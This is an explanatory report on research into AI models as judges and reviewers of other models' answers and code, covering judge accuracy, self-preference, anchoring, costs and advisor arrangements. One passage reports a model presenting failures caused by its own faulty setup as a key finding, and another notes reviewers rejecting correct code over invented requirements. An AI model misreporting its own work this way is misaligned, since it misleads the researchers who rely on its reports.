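Harder problems lower s, so TPR falls. When many wrong answers are possible, c is small and TNR stays high whatever the judge's ability, but when only a few are possible, a judge can do worse than chance. On a question with three options, a judge that always picks a wrong option rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning problems, many of which have three or four options. They didn't find it in mathematics, where answers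 are open-ended, or on the knowledge questions, which have up to ten options.

### Strong generators make errors that are harder to catch

Real judges also read the solution, and a good-looking one can persuade them, so the strength of the generator matters a great deal. As generators improved, judges accepted slightly more of their right answers but rejected far fewer of their wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

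The researchers found this even though they compared only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so it isn't simply because strong generators fail only on harder problems. Strong generators also make different kinds of errors. Weak generators often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never state a final answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for such faults and found fewer of them as generators got stronger. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so each later step looks fine.

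The pattern appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly all judges. It also appeared with Qwen3-235B, with two reasoning models, and with a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem before grading. The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 may still exaggerate the effect of strength alone, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company and may make similar mistakes.

### When a stronger judge grades better

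Averaged over all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own solving ability, though less neatly on the reasoning questions. The relationship looks different once problems are separated by difficulty:

| Share of attempts that succeeded | What happened as judges became better solvers |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | In mathematics, balanced accuracy rose at first and levelled off around 65%. In the other two areas it stayed flat. |
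| 40–50% (medium) | Balanced accuracy rose steadily, with a correlation above 0.9. |
| 80–90% (easy) | Balanced accuracy rose steadily until judges could solve about 90% of the problems, then much faster. |

On problems of medium difficulty, models that solve more also grade better, which fits the second idea. This pattern does not hold for the easiest and hardest problems. Among mathematics problems with a 20–30% success rate, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. If judges only compared answers, Qwen3-32B should have graded clearly better.

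Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points, so something other than solving ability must explain the gap. Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that the models differ in their ability to spot subtle errors in another model's reasoning. A judge that misses such an error may accept a wrong answer to a problem it can solve.

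"Hard" here means hard for 15 models from 2024 and 2025. Current leading models can probably solve most of these problems, which would make them easy or medium for a judge of that strength. The plateau shows that small improvements didn't help judges that were mostly failing, but a far stronger judge might still score above 65%.

### Using a judge to choose among answers

A developer can use a judge to filter a generator's answers before anyone sees them. The benefit depends on the generator as well as on the judge. If a share p of the generator's answers to a problem is right, the share that is right among the accepted answers is

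TPR × p / (TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p))

and the gain is this figure minus p. Take a generator that is right half the time and a judge that accepts 90% of right answers. With a TNR of 0.68, filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 74%. With a TNR of 0.17, it raises accuracy only to 52%.

Judges catch more of a weak generator's errors than a strong one's, so filtering answers with a judge can bring a weaker generator close to a stronger one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the judge. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time, filtering cut Gemma2-9B's gap to Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. This is a favourable case, since across all problems filtering usually closed only 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

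On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% unaided and 95.4% when GPT-4o filtered its answers, while GPT-4o answering alone scored 95.2%. Qwen3-4B therefore needed little help. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens (word fragments) to check an answer and 482 to produce one, so checking can save tokens, but the saving depends on how many answers GPT-4o has to check.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o as a filter with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The two gave similar gains on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. The formula shows why the gains converge in these situations, so the result is not necessarily good news for anyone who wants a cheap judge.

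- On easy problems there is little to gain. If 95% of answers are already right, a perfect judge adds 5 points.
- On the hardest problems, neither judge separates right answers from wrong ones well.
- With strong generators, both judges accept most of the wrong answers. On the reasoning questions, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and the smaller judge rejected slightly more of them than GPT-4o did.

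In all three situations, filtering with either judge added about 10 points or less. GPT-4o's advantage was largest in between, where a judge can help most. A weak judge can therefore match a strong one without being a good judge, since both could be adding almost nothing.

A small labelled sample can show whether two judges are close in accuracy or one is clearly better. The researchers measured both judges' balanced accuracy on half of the problems and used the results to choose a judge for the other half. On the hardest problems, the two were close, and choosing the cheaper one lowered accuracy only slightly. On somewhat easier problems, GPT-4o was clearly ahead, and using it raised accuracy substantially.

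### Judges from the same family

In the simple model above, a judge accepts more wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes as the generator. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks ranging from logic puzzles to social science. They compared models judging their own answers, answers from other models in their family (such as Llama 3 or Qwen2.5), and answers from other families. They measured the same gain from filtering, assuming that the generator keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer.

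Gains were largest when models judged answers from other families and smallest when they judged their own. Better solvers gained no more than others from judging themselves. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

For 12 of the models, the researchers also measured how similar their written solutions were. The more a judge's solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. This is consistent with judges and generators making the same mistakes, but part of the advantage of judging across families may come from differences in generator strength. When a strong model judges itself, the errors are hard to catch because the generator is strong. Many of the generators in other families are weaker, which raises the judge's average performance on them. Comparing judges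 of equal ability from different families on the same generator's answers would separate the two effects.

Another, simpler reason a strong model gains little from checking itself is that it has often done so already. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model is unlikely to catch errors the first one missed.

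Gains also varied by task. They were highest on Sudoku, logic puzzles that ask for true and false values satisfying every condition, and school and competition mathematics. They were lower on questions of general and scientific knowledge. So checking is easier than solving when the answer or its working contains what a judge needs to test it, but to check a bare fact, the judge needs the same knowledge as the generator.

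### Do models prefer their own answers?

Judges often favour their own answers, and earlier studies found this self-preference more often in stronger models. The cause could be bias, or stronger models could be writing better answers. Chen and colleagues separated the two by using questions with known answers. They call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is right and the other answer is wrong, and harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right.

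When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to. On mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two was right, its own was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer errors but were generally more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong, though this tendency was weaker for programs.

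The 96.6% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it mainly reflects that Qwen2.5-72B was a better solver than its opponents. If the model almost always picked its own answer when it was right, and picked it 86% of the time when it was wrong, then its answer must have been right in about 96% of these cases. A judge that always picked its own answer would therefore also have scored about 96%. This calculation is rough, since the 96.6% and 86% figures are averages over seven opponents, most of them much weaker.

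A judge can show harmful self-preference without recognising or favouring its own writing. If it misunderstood a problem when answering, it will probably misunderstand it again when grading, and its wrong answer will look right. This could also explain why stronger models show more harmful self-preference. They make fewer of the careless slips that a model may avoid on a second attempt, so their remaining errors are more likely to be ones they repeat. The similarity results from Lu and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, because judges there also accepted wrong answers from other models that resembled their own. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, which is what we would expect if repeated mistakes are part of the cause.

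These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem persists. In a newer study of 20 models, Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a model misreading its own mistake. In an experiment at Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge with the same misunderstanding would also take them for a striking result and miss the faulty setup that a competent researcher would notice.

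## Should a stronger model review a weaker model's work?

If a model repeats its own misunderstandings when it checks its work, the natural remedy is to have a better model check it instead. Companies organise people this way, with a junior who does the work and a senior who looks it over. With models, the hope is to get good answers without paying for the best model throughout. The argument runs roughly as follows:

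1. A stronger model finds errors that a peer, meaning a model of about the generator's own strength, would miss.
2. A weak model's errors are easier to spot than a strong model's.
3. Reviewing an answer costs less than producing one.
4. The reviewer judges the answer independently.
5. So a weak generator with a strong reviewer gives most of the strong model's quality at lower cost.

The claims about finding errors hold up fairly well. Models that are better at solving problems are usually better at judging answers, at least on problems of medium difficulty, and judges reject far more of a weak model's wrong answers than of a strong model's. In code review, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found bigger differences between reviewer models than between ways of organising the review, though these differences were not statistically conclusive. The claims about cost and independence hold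 up much less well.

### Two ways to measure the gain

Researchers usually test whether review helps by comparing the reviewed answers with the weaker model's originals. A stronger reviewer can hardly fail this test, because it could answer the question itself without using the original and still get credit for the whole improvement.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) adds a second comparison, with the stronger model answering alone. The researchers formed 48 pairs from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In each pair, each model reviewed the other's answers, for a total of 96 review directions. The models answered 2,500 mathematics questions, 2,500 knowledge questions, 832 programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions, and programs graded all the answers.

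Both models first answered every question alone. The reviewer then read the question and the generator's full response, with a warning that the response might be wrong. It had to keep a correct answer, fix an incorrect one, and write out a complete solution either way. Four quantities describe the result:

- Gain over the generator = accuracy after review − the generator's accuracy alone
- Gain over the stronger model = accuracy after review − the stronger model's accuracy alone
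- Capability gap = the stronger model's accuracy alone − the weaker model's accuracy alone
- Headroom = the share of questions that the weaker model gets right alone and the stronger model gets wrong

When a stronger model reviews a weaker model's answers, the gain over the weaker model equals the capability gap between them plus the gain over the stronger model alone, which can be negative. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.9% of the questions and Qwen3-8B solved 80.6% when each worked alone, a gap of 39.6 points calculated from unrounded scores. When Qwen reviewed Llama's answers, accuracy rose by 33.2 points (39.6 − 6.4) to about 74%, which was 6.4 points below Qwen's own score.

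Zhang and Shrestha call this kind of gain capability transfer, because it consists of answers the reviewer could have given alone. Their definition depends only on outcomes, so if Qwen can solve a question alone, a right answer after review counts as transfer even if Qwen got there by checking Llama's working. This may understate how much the review helped, but that doesn't matter to someone deciding which models to pay for.

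Headroom limits what a second model can add. A perfect chooser, which always picked a right answer when either model had one, would beat the stronger model by exactly the headroom. For Llama and Qwen this is only 1.2 points. In general,

headroom = (disagreement − capability gap) / 2

where disagreement is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. At a given level of disagreement, a wider gap leaves less headroom. So the fact that a weak model's errors are easy to spot is less helpful than it sounds. A much weaker generator gives the reviewer plenty of errors to correct, but it knows little that the reviewer doesn't.

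### Review against the stronger model alone

Zhang and Shrestha classed each direction by whether its gains were statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Accuracy after review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the generator | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the generator | 5 | 18 |
| Better than the generator, worse than the stronger model | 22 | – |
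| Better than the generator, level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
| Better than both | 1 | 8 |

Review beat the stronger model working alone in 9 of the 96 directions, and the stronger model was the reviewer in only one of those 9. That one win could be chance, since 48 comparisons with 95% intervals would produce about one even if review had no effect. On average, review by a stronger model raised accuracy 7.6 points above the generator's but left it 3.1 points below what the reviewer achieved alone. In programming, the average gain over the generator was only 2.7 points.

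The researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of gaps, so these averages don't describe the pairs a developer would normally pick. A developer would probably choose a reviewer much stronger than the generator, and the shortfall was larger for such pairs. Each extra 10 points of gap went with a result 1.8 points further below that of the stronger model alone.

A weaker reviewer often did real damage. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's programs by 12 points. But most of the wins also came from weaker reviewers, and seven of their eight wins were in pairs with a gap of 7 points or less. Among close pairs, the winning reviewers were better than the harmful ones at leaving the generator's right answers alone. On questions that only the generator could answer, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time with winning reviewers and 72% with harmful ones. The winning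 reviewers were no better at getting their own right answers into the final version.

### Why reviewers give up right answers

A stronger model should be most useful as a reviewer on questions that it can answer and the generator can't. Averaged over the pairs, the stronger model got only 40% of these questions right after reviewing the generator's answer, although it had got all of them right alone. In more than half of the cases it got wrong after review, it gave the generator's wrong answer. This is anchoring, in which the reviewer stays close to the answer it has just read.

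One question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only the square of a prime does, because its divisors are 1, the prime and the square itself. The largest prime whose square is below 1,000 is 31, and there are 11 primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed only the primes below 31, which left out 31 itself, and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it corrected the rule to primes "less than or equal to 31" but, like Llama, left 31 off its list and answered 10.

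Anchoring sometimes helps, because the generator is sometimes right when the reviewer would have been wrong. The detailed results give a kind of balance sheet for stronger reviewers. Per 100 questions, compared with the stronger model alone, review changed the number of right answers as follows:

- +5.8 from right answers that the generator had and the reviewer alone would have missed
- +2.9 from questions that both models missed alone
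- −9.8 from the reviewer's own right answers, which it gave up
- −1.9 from questions that both models got right alone

The total is about −3. Stronger reviewers kept roughly three quarters of the headroom. They kept the generator's right answers largely because they tended to keep its answers, right or wrong, and they lost more from its errors than they gained.

To test whether any second look at a problem leads a model to change right answers, Zhang and Shrestha had models review their own answers under the same prompt. On 1,000 mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B got 783 right alone, 788 after reviewing its own work, and 743 after reviewing the work of Ministral-8B, a much weaker model. Self-preference may make a model's review of its own work look steadier than it should, but it can't explain why Qwen got 40 fewer right after reading Ministral's solutions than it did alone, so the loss came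 from those solutions.

Telling the reviewer to solve the question before it looks at the generator's answer did not help. Across four directions of review, reviewers given this instruction kept 55% of the right answers that only they had, compared with 61% under the ordinary prompt. In mathematics they often skipped the instruction. When they did commit to an answer first, it was often the generator's, because both texts were in the same input and the reviewer could not avoid processing them together. But when a reviewer committed to a right answer and the generator's was wrong, it kept its own in 143 of 144 cases. A developer who wants the reviewer's own opinion therefore has to ask for it in a separate request, without the generator's answer.

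### Does longer reasoning cure it?

For most of these runs, the researchers turned off the extended reasoning that many newer models do before answering. This is the result's most serious limitation, because a model that reasons at length might check the generator's solution rather than follow it.

A smaller test partly supports that idea. Working alone, Qwen3-8B answered 482 of 500 mathematics questions correctly with reasoning on, up from 414 with it off. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's answers with reasoning on, it kept its correct answer on 93% of the questions that Llama had got wrong and it had got right alone, compared with 77% without reasoning. It hardly ever adopted Llama's wrong answer, but it still scored 2.8 points lower as a reviewer than it did alone.

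When it reviewed answers from Qwen3-32B, it finished 3.0 points below that score and lost 21 of the 64 right answers that only it had. In 14 of those 21 cases, it switched to Qwen3-32B's answer. The reviewer seems to have followed a less accurate model, although Zhang and Shrestha describe this as following a stronger generator. Qwen3-32B was answering without extended reasoning and solved about 85% of the full mathematics set, while the reviewer was now solving 96% of this sample. Perhaps the reviewer switched because a bigger model's solutions look sounder even when they are wrong.

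With reasoning on for both models, all three Qwen3 models in the test scored 96 to 98% alone, and the reviewed answers always scored within a point of the stronger model alone. The questions had become too easy to show much about the effect of review. Zhang and Shrestha didn't test the leading closed models, so it's unknown how strongly those models anchor on a weak generator's work. Their reviewers also rewrote answers. A judge that returns only a verdict can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, although it can still accept a wrong one.

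### What a review costs

In the experiment, review took more compute than using the stronger model alone, even though reading is quicker than writing. With compute measured as the model's size times the number of tokens it reads and writes, review took 2.8 times as much when the stronger model reviewed and 2.6 times as much when the weaker one did.

Those ratios are somewhat too high. In some pairs, the weaker model was the larger one. In mathematics, for example, Mistral-Small-24B scored 13 points below Qwen3-4B, and few developers would pay for a generator that is bigger and worse. Commercial providers also charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Counting each written token as four read tokens lowers the ratios to 2.2 and 2.0.

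Even if the generator had been free, reviewing its answer would have cost more than having the reviewer answer the question itself. The reviewer had to read the generator's whole answer and then wrote 80 to 100% as much as it would have written alone.

The saving depends on how much the strong model has to write. Suppose the strong model costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the weak model costs a quarter as much. Suppose also that each question is 200 tokens long and each answer is 1,000.

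| Arrangement | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Weak model alone | $10.40 |
| Strong model alone | $41.60 |
| Weak model answers, strong model rewrites | $60.00 |
| Weak model answers, strong model returns a 100-token verdict | $24.00 |

A short verdict is cheap, but it does not correct the wrong answers. If the strong model then answers every rejected question from scratch, the arrangement costs more than using the strong model alone once it rejects over 42% of the answers. Reasoning before the verdict is also expensive, because providers bill it as output. In this example, 440 extra tokens of reasoning per verdict would use up the whole saving before the strong model had corrected any answers.

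### Choosing between two independent answers

If a second model is useful because it answers independently, it makes sense to have both models answer separately and then pick one answer. Zhang and Shrestha built a selector to do this, a small statistical classifier fitted separately to each pair of models. It uses measures such as the probabilities the models gave to their own words, the length of each answer and whether the two agree, and it never reads the answers for meaning. It returns the weaker model's answer only when it rates that answer as more likely to be right.

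The selector was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone, and it was not significantly worse in any of the 48 pairs. With the same number of model calls, it beat stronger-model review by 4.2 points and weaker-model review by 2.7.

The difference is clearest on questions that only one of the two models could answer. The figures below come from mathematics and knowledge questions, with the stronger model reviewing.

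| Method | Right answers | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 56.4% | 2 |
| Stronger model alone | 73.2% | 1 |
| Reviewer reads its own earlier answer beside the generator's | 74–75% | 3 |
| Selector | 79.4% | 2 |

Showing the reviewer its own earlier answer removed most of the harm from anchoring, but this required a third model call and did only slightly better than using the stronger model alone.

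The selector is also poor value. It scored 1.2 points higher than the stronger model alone but cost 1.9 times as much, and it needs questions with known answers to learn from, 1,000 per pair in mathematics and knowledge. A simpler rule, which returns whichever answer its model wrote with more confidence, needs no such questions but finished 3.7 points below the stronger model.

The decision model Jev did better. It read both answers in both orders and estimated which was right. Choosing the answer it rated more likely to be right gave 4.1 points over the stronger model alone, more than half of the headroom, and cost $0.04 to $0.21 per 1,000 questions on top of the two answers. The comparison with review isn't like for like, because Jev required an extra call to an outside model. Still, using a separate judge to choose between two independent answers gained far more than having either model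 rewrite the other's work.

### A strong model that advises

Anthropic sells an arrangement that avoids much of this cost. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, April 2026) introduced it using three of the company's model families, which are, from cheapest to most expensive, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Haiku or Sonnet carries out a long task, such as fixing a bug, and can consult Opus on decisions it can't handle. Opus reads the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It doesn't use tools or write any of the final output, so the weaker model makes the final decisions.

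The costs are different when the strong model only advises, because it writes so little. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, a typical consultation produces 400 to 700 tokens of advice, or 1,400 to 1,800 including the advisor's reasoning. A long coding task can require many times that. But the advisor still has to read everything so far, and Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, its programming tool, each call processes the full transcript again at the advisor's rates.

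All the performance figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 with an Opus 4.6 advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, an Opus advisor raised Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2%.

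Both gains are measured against the weaker model alone, which is the comparison most favorable to review. The Sonnet comparison is also confounded, because Sonnet alone ran with extended reasoning, while Sonnet with the advisor ran without it and with a special prompt. Turning reasoning off saves money on its own, so the 11.9% saving may not be due to the advisor. The Haiku gain is too large to dismiss, but Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% below Sonnet alone, though it cost 85% less per task.

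The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* later reported a comparison with the strong model alone, using company figures for Sonnet 5 with advice from Fable 5, a more expensive model than Opus. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score at 63% of the cost, with roughly one consultation per task. This fits the senior-reviewer argument because the pair gave up some quality to save money, while the reviewers in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment gave up quality and cost more. How much of the 92% is due to the advice depends on how well Sonnet 5 does by itself.

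### When the weaker model doesn't ask

The advisor can help only when the weaker model consults it, and a weak model has trouble knowing when it needs help. Lehrburger (2026), who works at Anthropic, shows this in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* with ten invented car-insurance claims. The model had to approve each claim, deny it, pass it to a supervisor or refer it to the fraud unit. Lehrburger ran each setup twice. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons and investigates.

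| Setup | Claims right out of 10, in two runs | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low effort | 10, 10 | 12.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 10, 10 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 9, 8 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 advisor | 8, 8 | 6.3 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7, 4 | 1.9 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 advisor | 9, 7 | 11.1 cents |

Haiku improved with the advisor but cost more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort, which made no mistakes. Low-effort Sonnet didn't improve with the advisor. Ten claims are too few to rank setups that differ by one or two. The models were right on the claims they consulted the advisor on, and failed on borderline claims they decided alone. Lehrburger argues that the weaker model lacks the judgment it would need to recognise hard cases.

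Anthropic found in an internal test that a short reminder to consult the advisor raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points. But a reminder can come too early. On tasks where the weaker model would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn to ask, a reminder before the second turn was associated with scores 3 to 4 points lower, probably because the advisor had too little information.

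The company's suggested prompt for coding has the model consult the advisor before settling on an approach and again when the task appears finished. Besides helping with planning, the early call may reduce anchoring, because the advisor hasn't yet seen a solution. But the evidence on timing is mixed. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* describes an Anthropic engineer's experiment in which checkpoints during the task helped more than advice at the start.

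### When the arrangement makes sense

A strong model is most useful as an advisor when a task is long, most of its steps are routine, and using the strong model for all of them would cost too much. In that role, it reads a lot and writes little, but affects many later steps. Anthropic calls the advisor a weaker fit for single questions, where there is nothing to plan, and for work in which every step needs the stronger model. The benefit also shrinks as the weaker model approaches the advisor's ability. For short questions with definite answers, like those in Zhang and Shrestha's tests, asking the strong model directly is usually better.

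Running the strong model at lower effort is also worth trying before adding a second model. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, gives figures for two hard benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at low effort for $0.30 per question and about 61% at maximum effort for $2.23. That is 87% of the score for 13% of the cost. Low effort was a poor substitute on the hardest tasks of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, where Fable 5 scored 11.5% for $5.35 per task, compared with 30.9% for $19.00 at maximum effort. A weaker model with an advisor could be more useful on tasks like these, if it can do the routine parts.

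When a weaker model does most of the work, a criterion other than its own confidence should determine when to involve the stronger one. For insurance claims, Lehrburger suggests a payout threshold or a range of fraud scores. A program can check either at almost no cost, and the weaker model can't skip the consultation.

Sometimes the weak answer already exists because a customer or another company's system wrote it. The cost of generating it then doesn't matter, and the choice is between reviewing the answer and redoing it. If accuracy matters more than price, the anchoring results are a reason to have the strong model write its own answer in a separate request before comparing it with the existing one.

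A developer can also pay for a stronger model's help once instead of for every answer. In a customer-support test that Martin describes, Sonnet 5 at low effort handled 88.9% of the training tickets correctly at about one cent each. Claude Code then read the failed tickets and added the missing rules to Sonnet's instructions, which raised accuracy to 98.9% at the same cost per ticket. On 14 tickets not used in the tuning, the new setup scored 90.5%, compared with 78.6% for the original setup, which used the older and more expensive Opus 4.8. Fourteen tickets are too few to establish how large the improvement is.

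## What stronger and weaker reviewers do in code review

Code is a good test of reviewers because running it can show whether the writer or the reviewer was right. Experimenters run each program on hidden tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs that neither the writer nor the reviewer has seen. The results show whether the reviewer fixed a broken program, left a working one alone or broke it. The test is also realistic, since many developers already have one coding tool write a change and another check it.

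### Claude and Codex review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 116 medium and hard Python problems from programming contests. Each model wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed both its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code, and it had to return a complete program, even if it only copied the draft.

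| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate | Programs fixed | Programs broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | none | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Claude's review greatly improved Codex's drafts, but the pair still solved two fewer problems than Claude alone, at about twice the cost. Codex's review made Claude's work worse, fixing 3 of its 10 failing programs but breaking 13 of the 106 that worked.

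Part of that harm comes from how good Claude's drafts already were. When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64% of the failing programs (21 of 33) and broke 7% of the working ones (6 of 83). At the same rates, reviewing Claude's drafts would have fixed about 6 programs and broken about 8. In general, if a reviewer fixes a share f of bad drafts and breaks a share b of good ones, review does more harm than good once the share of good drafts exceeds

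f / (f + b)

which is about 90% for Codex's rates on its own work. So a reviewer that is useful for a weak writer can be harmful for a strong one without getting any worse at reviewing. Codex did worse on Claude's drafts than this calculation predicts, but 13 broken programs are too few to show that it handles another model's code less carefully than its own.

Xiang and colleagues also read some of the cases. In one, Claude had tracked a moving median with a sorted list, which worked, but Codex replaced the list with a different data structure and the program failed the tests. When reviewing, Claude seemed more inclined to keep a draft's structure and repair one part, although the researchers did not count how often each reviewer rewrote a program. The prompt may have encouraged rewriting because it required the reviewer to write out a program even to approve a draft.

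Part of the gain for Codex's drafts may come from fixing formatting rather than bugs. One program failed only because formatting marks around it stopped the evaluator from reading it, and Claude fixed this by removing them. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, both now superseded, and uses self-contained puzzles that are much simpler than changes to a large codebase.

### A new session or a different model

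Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own programs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* tested whether an outside model would find errors that the writer can't see. The test used ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers were three outside models from different price tiers and Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session, with no memory of writing the work. A program compared each reviewer's list of faults with the planted errors.

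The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported faults that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found). When reviewers saw only the work, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.0%, Claude 28.6% and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.0%. None of the outside models differed significantly from Claude. On the ten code items, Claude scored 40.7%, GPT-5.4 29.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.4%, but ten items are too few to establish a ranking.

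The case for an outside reviewer looks better when two reviews are combined. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two separate reviews by Claude together found 64. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at this task rather than from it missing different errors than Claude does.

Comparing the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 is a fairer test of independence. On the 29 items where all the sessions worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. Two GPT-5.4 reviews therefore have most of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews.

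The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reviewer's independence from the effect of its capability, because replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 changes both, along with the software and the system instructions. Each tier has only one model, and the tiers come from the vendors' marketing because nobody measured how well each model does this kind of work alone. Claude wrote everything, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 would lose its advantage when reviewing its own work. Separating the two effects would require several writers, each reviewed by itself and by outside models of equal measured ability.

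Measurement problems add to the uncertainty. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds of reviews, and the headline comparison uses the best round. The matching program searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in that round were in English, so it may have missed some correct findings. It also counted a real fault as a false alarm if nobody had planted it.

Even so, the models found partly different errors. The mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, only 35 of which both reviewers caught. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 96, so they also tended to miss the same errors. A drawback of outside models is that they sometimes reported that a tool or feature did not exist, apparently because they had not learned about it in training.

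### Rejecting correct code

Most current code reviewers have too high a false rejection rate (1 − TPR), the share of correct programs that they reject. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models judge 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Eleven models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%.

False alarms matter as much as missed bugs for several reasons. Most submitted code may be correct, so even a low false rejection rate can produce many of them. Someone has to investigate each one, and if the reviewer also rewrites the code, it may break something that worked. People also stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI accepted a reviewer that finds somewhat fewer bugs in exchange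 for fewer false alarms. They value a reported fault at

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug caught early saves an hour, checking a report takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A report is then worth making only if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. For minor faults that would take 15 minutes to fix later, the chance has to be at least 80%.

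How a developer asks for a review also affects false rejection. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) compared two prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, and the other also asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. The longer prompt made models reject more correct programs. In 4,190 explanations for such rejections, the most common complaint was a general claim that the logic was wrong, and 14% invented a requirement.

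*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models from vendors' cheaper tiers. Farrag first checked the programs against stronger tests, which left 424 correct and 612 buggy programs in Python and Java. The full prompt raised the false rejection rate from 10.6% to 16.0%, a much smaller increase than in the original study. The models accepted about 1% of buggy programs under either prompt. When they correctly rejected a program under the full prompt, their proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time, so developers get useful fixes in return for the extra false alarms.

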